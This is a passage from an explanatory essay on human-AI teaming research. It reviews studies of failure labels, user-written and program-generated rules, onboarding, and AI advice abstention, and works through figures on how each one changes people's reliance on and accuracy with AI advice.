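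The two AI groups did not differ significantly in their stated trust in the AI, their ratings of its helpfulness or their willingness to use it again. These questions were about the AI as a whole, so someone who came to trust it more on ordinary birds and less on woodpeckers could have given the same answer as before.

### What people did with a label

On the weak cases, labels clearly helped in only one of six groups, the woodpeckers. People could tell the two species apart reasonably well without help, but people who saw the AI's unlabelled answers did significantly worse. Those who also saw the label did about as well as people working alone. The label seems to have prompted them to use knowledge they already had.

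People had little knowledge of their own to use in judging the reviews. Participants without an AI got about 56% right, and Cabrera and colleagues suggest that those who saw a label did not know whether to override the AI even when it was probably wrong.

Because a review is either genuine or fake, reversing the answers of an AI that is right only 20% of the time would give the right answer 80% of the time. A participant who followed the AI on every unlabelled review and reversed its answer on every labelled one would have got 26 of the 30 right, or 87%. Participants with labels averaged about 70%, slightly less than they would have got by following the AI every time. They may have needed a label that told them to choose the other answer.

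### When a missing label counts as approval

Cabrera and colleagues propose that labels might raise reliance on ordinary cases because an AI whose errors fall into well-defined groups looks more dependable everywhere else. A user who has seen labels on some cases may also take a missing label to mean that someone has checked this kind of case and found no problem. And like an explanation of why an aid errs, a label can give users a reason not to count a mistake against the AI in general.

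A missing label should count for more when the labels are more complete. If the app labels every weak plant, the gardener with last season's records should raise her estimate for the unlabeled plants from 85% to 95%, as before. If she knows the app labels only half of the weak plants, she should raise her estimate only to 89%.

The timing of the results gives this account some support. In the review task, both AI groups started at about the same accuracy, and people with labels pulled ahead later. Their accuracy rose by about 18 points from the first case to the last. In the bird task, the accuracy of people with labels rose by about nine points. We would expect a delay if unlabelled cases gain from the contrast, because a missing label means little to someone who has not yet seen a label. But the researchers found these trends in an exploratory analysis of all the cases together, and they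 did not report testing whether people with labels improved faster than people without them.

Approval by omission becomes a problem when the labels are incomplete. Suppose that without labels, the gardener recognizes half the seedlings and judges those by eye, which makes her 88% accurate. The makers then label 40% of the seedlings. If she stops looking for seedlings and follows the app on every unlabelled plant, her accuracy drops slightly, to 87.4%, even though every label is correct. Cabrera and colleagues labelled every case in the weak groups, so their participants did not face this risk.

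### Lessons that users write for themselves

To write a label, someone must already know where the AI fails and how to describe the failure. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) instead had an algorithm choose instructive examples and asked users to put the pattern into words.

Their 150 online workers answered questions about short passages from Wikipedia. The AI was a simulation that was always right on some of 11 topics, such as soccer or music, and always wrong on the others. The researchers divided the workers into three groups of 50:

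- One group answered nine practice questions. After each, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer, two contrasting examples and the words most typical of similar questions. They then wrote a lesson about when to use the AI.
- Another group also answered nine questions and wrote lessons, but had only highlighted words to help them find the pattern. They then viewed nine more examples.
- An untaught group went straight to the test.

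The test had 15 questions, of which the AI got seven right and eight wrong. For each question, participants could answer it themselves or press a button to let the AI answer. Taught participants could reread their lessons but could not see the AI's answer before deciding. Untaught participants could see it, which gave them an advantage.

Mozannar and colleagues do not report reliance separately for the AI's strong and weak topics, but we can calculate it from their averages. Scores are out of 100 and measure how closely an answer's wording matches that of the correct answer. The AI's answers scored either 100 or 0, so the average score on the questions people left to the AI equals the percentage of those questions it got right. We use this to calculate the last two rows of the table.

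| | Untaught | Lessons with contrasting examples | Lessons with highlights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 57.6 | 58.2 | 52.9 |
| Left to the AI, all questions | 49% | 55% | 45% |
| Left to the AI, strong topics | 61% | 60% | 47% |
| Left to the AI, weak topics | 39% | 51% | 44% |

People who were given contrasting examples used the AI on its strong topics about as often as people who had no lessons. Their lessons don't seem to have lowered their trust in the AI across the board, but they didn't improve the average score either. People who were given only highlights used the AI much less on its strong topics.

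The untaught group is hard to compare with the others, because seeing the AI's answers probably helped its participants accept good ones and reject bad ones. The two taught groups are easier to compare, since neither could see the answers. The 13-point gap between them on topics where the AI was strong suggests that helping people find the edges of a failure region helps them keep relying on the AI outside it.

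The lessons people wrote are consistent with that interpretation. Of the 50 people who saw contrasting examples, 25 described the topics correctly, compared with 14 of the 50 who saw only highlights. Some of the others got the scope of a topic wrong, writing for example that the AI was "good at people" when it was good at musicians.

In the group with contrasting examples, people who wrote accurate lessons scored 62.8 and the others scored 53.5. People who read carefully may write better lessons and also answer more questions correctly, so this gap doesn't measure the value of a good lesson. Knowing where an AI fails evidently doesn't guarantee that people will act on it, since even those with accurate lessons left the AI about 47% of the questions on its weak topics, where it was always wrong.

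The nine practice questions covered nine of the 11 topics, so the other two allow a small test of whether participants also came to doubt the AI on topics nobody had mentioned. On those two, taught participants left 47% of questions to the AI and untaught participants left 43%, each with a margin of error of about 12 points. The results show no sign that teaching lowered reliance on these topics, but the margins are too wide to rule it out.

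### Rules found by a program

Half the users had failed to describe the regions correctly. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that writes the descriptions for users instead, based on records of people's decisions.

The program searches for groups of similar cases where a simple rule, "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would most improve on what people already do. A language model then drafts a description of each group and revises it after seeing cases the draft wrongly covers or fails to cover. One draft described a group of road images as highways at night. The program then found an image of a busy street at night that resembled the description but lay outside the group, and the final version specified that the highway was uncongested.

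During *onboarding*, the training before people start work, participants judged one case from each group and learned whether they and the AI were right. They then read the description, the rule, and the accuracy of people and the AI on that kind of case. Finally, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong. Some rules recommended using the AI, so participants learned about its strengths as well as its failures.

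The researchers tested onboarding on two tasks. In the first, which had 50 people in each main condition, participants looked for traffic lights in blurred road images with the help of an image-recognition model. In the second, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with the help of GPT-3.5. Some participants had no onboarding but saw the program's recommendation on screen whenever a rule applied. The researchers measured reliance as the share of cases in which people pressed a button to use the AI's answer.

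| | Traffic lights: accuracy | Traffic lights: reliance | Exam questions: accuracy | Exam questions: reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | – | 52.8% | – |
| AI alone | 79.0% | – | 72.9% | – |
| Both, no onboarding | 77.2% | 16.5% | 75.0% | 40.0% |
| Both, with onboarding | 82.6% | 25.5% | 74.4% | 40.6% |
| Both, recommendations only | 81.4% | 21.4% | 69.8% | 34.2% |

Onboarding raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points (p = .042 after correction for multiple tests). Reliance rose by nine points, which is borderline significant by a rough calculation. On the exam questions, onboarding changed neither accuracy nor reliance. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's explanations already helped people there, since they often expressed uncertainty when the model didn't have the answer.

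These figures combine cases from the strong and failure regions, so they don't directly show whether reliance fell where the AI was strong. For traffic lights, a fall is unlikely. If people had used the AI less in its strong region, the overall rise in reliance would have had to come from using it more where it was weak. Both changes would have lowered accuracy, but accuracy went up. This could still have happened if practice made people enough better at spotting traffic lights to outweigh these losses.

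Practice may also explain some of the rise in reliance. Another group worked through examples with feedback but without descriptions or rules. They used the AI on 24.4% of images and got 80.4% right. Their accuracy was not significantly higher than that of people with no onboarding. It was 2.2 points lower than with full onboarding, but that gap could easily be chance.

Every participant, including those in the comparison groups, first read a card listing the AI's accuracy on several kinds of case, so the experiment compared detailed teaching with brief teaching. The traffic-light card shows that an accurate description can be hard to use. It gave the AI's accuracy as 62% on images with one to four traffic lights and 86% on images with none, but anyone who could tell these images apart would not need the AI.

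On exam questions, people who saw recommendations without onboarding were about five points less accurate than people who had neither, though the difference is not significant after correction (p = .101). They also took six seconds longer per question. Their reliance on the AI was 5.8 points lower, even though the AI was 20 points more accurate than they were on this task. If they had rejected its advice regardless of quality, that fall in reliance would explain only about one point of lost accuracy, so most of the drop must have some other cause, perhaps chance.

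### An AI that sometimes withholds its advice

Developers can also make an AI decline to give advice on cases it is likely to get wrong. Users then have no bad advice to reject, but they learn that the AI has limits every time it declines. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects users' responses to the advice they still receive.

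In a preregistered experiment, 455 people each made eight decisions about matters such as investments, credit cards and debt. Each decision had two equally good options and two or three worse ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

One group had an AI that advised on every decision. The other group read that the AI would give advice when its input was judged beneficial. The researchers randomly picked two of the third through sixth decisions, and for those two this group saw only "No advice available." The AI's advice was always good, so its quality could not explain any difference in how people treated it.

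On the last two decisions, the AI always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen. Wolczynski and colleagues report the share of people who switched (the switch fraction) separately for people who rated their own financial skill highly and for everyone else.

| | AI always advised | AI withheld advice twice |
|---|---|---|
| Saw themselves as expert (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
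| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Withholding advice affected self-rated experts and everyone else significantly differently (p = .016), but the effect within each group is less certain. By a rough calculation from the published results, the rise among self-rated experts has a p-value of about .07 before adjusting for other differences between participants. Among everyone else, the true effect could plausibly range from a 15-point fall to a 3-point rise. Because this group was about three times as large as the self-rated experts, the two changes almost exactly cancel, and the average alone would have shown no effect.

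The difference depended on how people saw themselves. The researchers found no such pattern when they grouped participants by how often their first choices were good.

Among self-rated experts, withholding some advice seems to have prevented a decline in how often they accepted it. The researchers looked at decisions where these experts had first chosen a poor option, so that the advice could help them. Among experts who had some advice withheld, acceptance rose from 61% before the first withheld message to 67% afterwards. Over the same period, it fell from 57% to 41% among those who always received advice, although the advice had never been wrong.

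Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own judgement. Self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the AI withheld some advice (2.14 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), while other participants reported the same effort either way. But reduced effort explains only a small part of the result. In the researchers' analysis, it raised experts' acceptance by 2.3 percentage points, whereas the effects on the two groups differed by about 19 points. Participants also rated their effort after the last decision, so their ratings may partly reflect how readily they had accepted the advice.

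This experiment also bears on the idea that people trust an AI more on unlabelled cases because of the contrast with labelled ones. Participants had read that the AI gave advice when this was likely to help, so they had reason to treat any advice it gave as approved, which should have raised their confidence in its recommendations. The researchers looked for such a rise among self-rated experts, relative to everyone else, and found a difference of only 2.8 points on a 100-point scale (p = .489).

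### Labelling a case or withholding advice on it

For system designers, the 2026 result suggests that the frequency of signals matters as well as their content. Labeling every case would give users more to weigh each time, and self-rated experts might respond by ignoring the advice. Cabrera and colleagues likewise recommend describing only failures that are common or have serious consequences, so that people don't stop reading the descriptions.

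But labels differ from withheld advice. A label identifies the kind of case the AI handles poorly, and people still see the AI's advice. When the researchers withheld advice, participants had no error to see, and because the decisions were chosen at random, they couldn't learn to expect missing advice on a particular kind of decision. We therefore can't assume that people who saw themselves as expert in the financial task would respond to labels in the same way.

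If an AI withholds advice in its failure region, users automatically rely on their own judgment there, and the gain in accuracy can outweigh some loss elsewhere. If the gardener's app gave no advice on seedlings, she would have to judge them by eye and would gain the full six points of accuracy, as long as she kept following its advice on grown plants. Rejecting 5% of that advice would reduce the gain by less than one point. The margin is much smaller when the failure is rare. If seedlings were only 5% of her plants, withholding advice on them would add 1.5 points. Rejecting 5% of the advice on grown plants would then lower her accuracy by about one point, and rejecting 15%, the largest plausible fall in reliance among people who did not see themselves as experts, would lower it by almost three.

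Whether a label would help a user more depends on what she can do with poor advice. In the hotel-review task, people relying on their own judgement were right a little over half the time, so withholding the AI's answers on the ten reviews it handled poorly would have left them at about that level. Clearly telling them to reverse those answers would have made them right on seven of the ten.
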